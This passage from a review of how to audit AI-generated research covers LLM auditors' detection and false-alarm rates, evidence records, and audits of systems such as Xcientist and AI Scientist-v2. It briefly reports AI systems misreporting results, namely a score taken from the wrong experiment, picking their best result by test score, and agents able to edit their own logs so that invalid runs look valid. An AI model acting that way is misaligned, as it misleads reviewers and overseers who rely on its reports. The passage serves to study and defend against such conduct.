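In a second test, Dong used 280 small tables of scientific data, half of which had a planted fault. Fixed rules based on the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faults with no false alarms. The LLM caught 65 and flagged four clean tables, but the two methods together caught 112. In one case the LLM found a value in the wrong unit by reasoning that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometers couldn't have an average radius of 1.6 picometers. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, though a one-line program can find such rows.

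LLMs did much worse at judging whether code was correct. Dong had an auditor from a different company than the code's author look for bugs in short programs that had passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones:

| Code | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General programs, one reading | 10.7% | not given |
| General programs, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
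| Scientific code, whole problem as the task, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, one step as the task, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The scientific programs came from a benchmark that splits large problems into steps, and the visible tests were left out. When the instructions described the whole problem, the auditor often flagged a correct step for not solving all of it. Naming the step as the task raised balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68, even though the auditor caught fewer defects. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the instructions the auditor received.

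Some of the misses probably came from incomplete instructions. The first three model families Dong tested missed 57 of the 110 defective general programs in every reading. Two models judged that in 44 of the 57, the written instructions didn't say what the program should do in the case the hidden tests checked. An auditor of AI-generated research will often face the same problem, because a method section rarely specifies every detail of the code. No person rated any of Dong's cases, and the artifacts were small, so the results may not carry over to a project with thousands of lines of code and weeks of logs.

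Results on real papers are also modest. Dong cites Baumgärtner and Gurevych's *SciCoQA* (2026), in which the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. If that rate held for AI-generated papers, an LLM reviewer would miss more than half of the discrepancies even with the right files. Dong also cites a study of statistical scripts in which LLM reviewers found nearly all the planted flaws but objected to 17–50% of the correct scripts.

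### What a research system has to record

A reviewer can trace a claim only if the system saved the evidence for it. AI Scientist-v2 kept a results file for each side experiment, which allowed Meng and colleagues to show that it had reported a score from the wrong experiment. Without that file, they would have known only that the score didn't reproduce.

To make a number traceable, a system has to record the exact version of the code and data, the settings, and the run and output file it came from. Dong's system requires the model to attach a file name and a quoted passage to every number in a report. A program then checks that the passage exists and contains the number, so nobody has to trust the model's account of the number's source.

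Reviewers need records of discarded runs, not just successful ones, to detect whether a system picked its best result by test score. They also need the original plan and each revision to detect whether the method changed along the way. Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences and journals require logs of the agent's decisions, the code it ran and its intermediate results, while allowing for storage costs and proprietary systems.

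*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Xcientist, a research system built around such records. Before each stage of an experiment, the system writes down what the code must implement, which comparisons it must run and which files it must produce. A separate program or model checks the output before the next stage begins, and the system records failed checks and repairs.

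Wang and colleagues then audited claims by Xcientist and three other systems on three research problems. They checked whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code implemented them, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. A claim could pass a check, fail it, or be impossible to verify from the records. Adding up their counts gives:

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatch | Impossible to verify |
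|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 0.9% | 50.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 5.7% | 41.8% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 5.4% | 58.6% |

Xcientist and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, but they differed greatly in how many claims the auditors could check. EvoScientist's unverifiable claims might all be true, or many might be false. The audit therefore shows that better records make claims easier to check, but not that they make the research more accurate. Xcientist's developers ran the audit themselves.

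Better artifacts can also make attempts to reproduce a paper more reliable. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports a human check of 409 reproduction tasks from eight papers. It found 33 invalid outcomes when the attempts used the original code and six when they used refined artifacts. An automated auditor caught five of those six and raised one false alarm.

Reviewing the code and logs works only if the agent can't write its own evidence. If an agent can edit its logs after a crash, the logs from an invalid run can look the same as those from a valid one, and reviewing them has the same limit as reviewing the paper alone. The software that runs the experiments should therefore write the logs and store them where the agent can't change them. The logs still have to be interpreted. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this but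 notes that the field still lacks a standard one.

### The cost of checking

Fixed checks take almost no computing power once the records exist, so a conference could run them on every paper. An LLM reviewer needs more because it has to read the code and logs, which can be much longer than the paper. Re-running an experiment takes about as much computing power as the original run, or several times as much if the results vary by chance. This is practical for a program that finishes in minutes but not for one that trains a large model for weeks. A reviewer only needs to re-run the experiments reported in the paper, not the failed attempts that came before them.

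False alarms cost human time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects contain one of Luo and colleagues' pitfalls. At the rates implied by their results, the auditor would flag:

| Auditor sees | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 68 | 208 | 25% |
| Paper, code and logs | 158 | 128 | 55% |

People would have to look at nearly the same number of projects with or without the artifacts, but with them they would find more than twice as many flawed ones. As with citation checks, false alarms accumulate when each project goes through several checks. If each of five checks wrongly flags 16% of sound projects and the errors are independent, 58% of sound projects will get at least one flag.

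The auditor with artifacts would also miss 42 flawed projects, which people would not find by checking only the projects it flagged. Liu and colleagues propose that people also inspect a random sample of the cases that seem uncontroversial. In this example, a random sample of 100 unflagged projects would contain about six with the pitfall, enough to show that the auditor was missing some.
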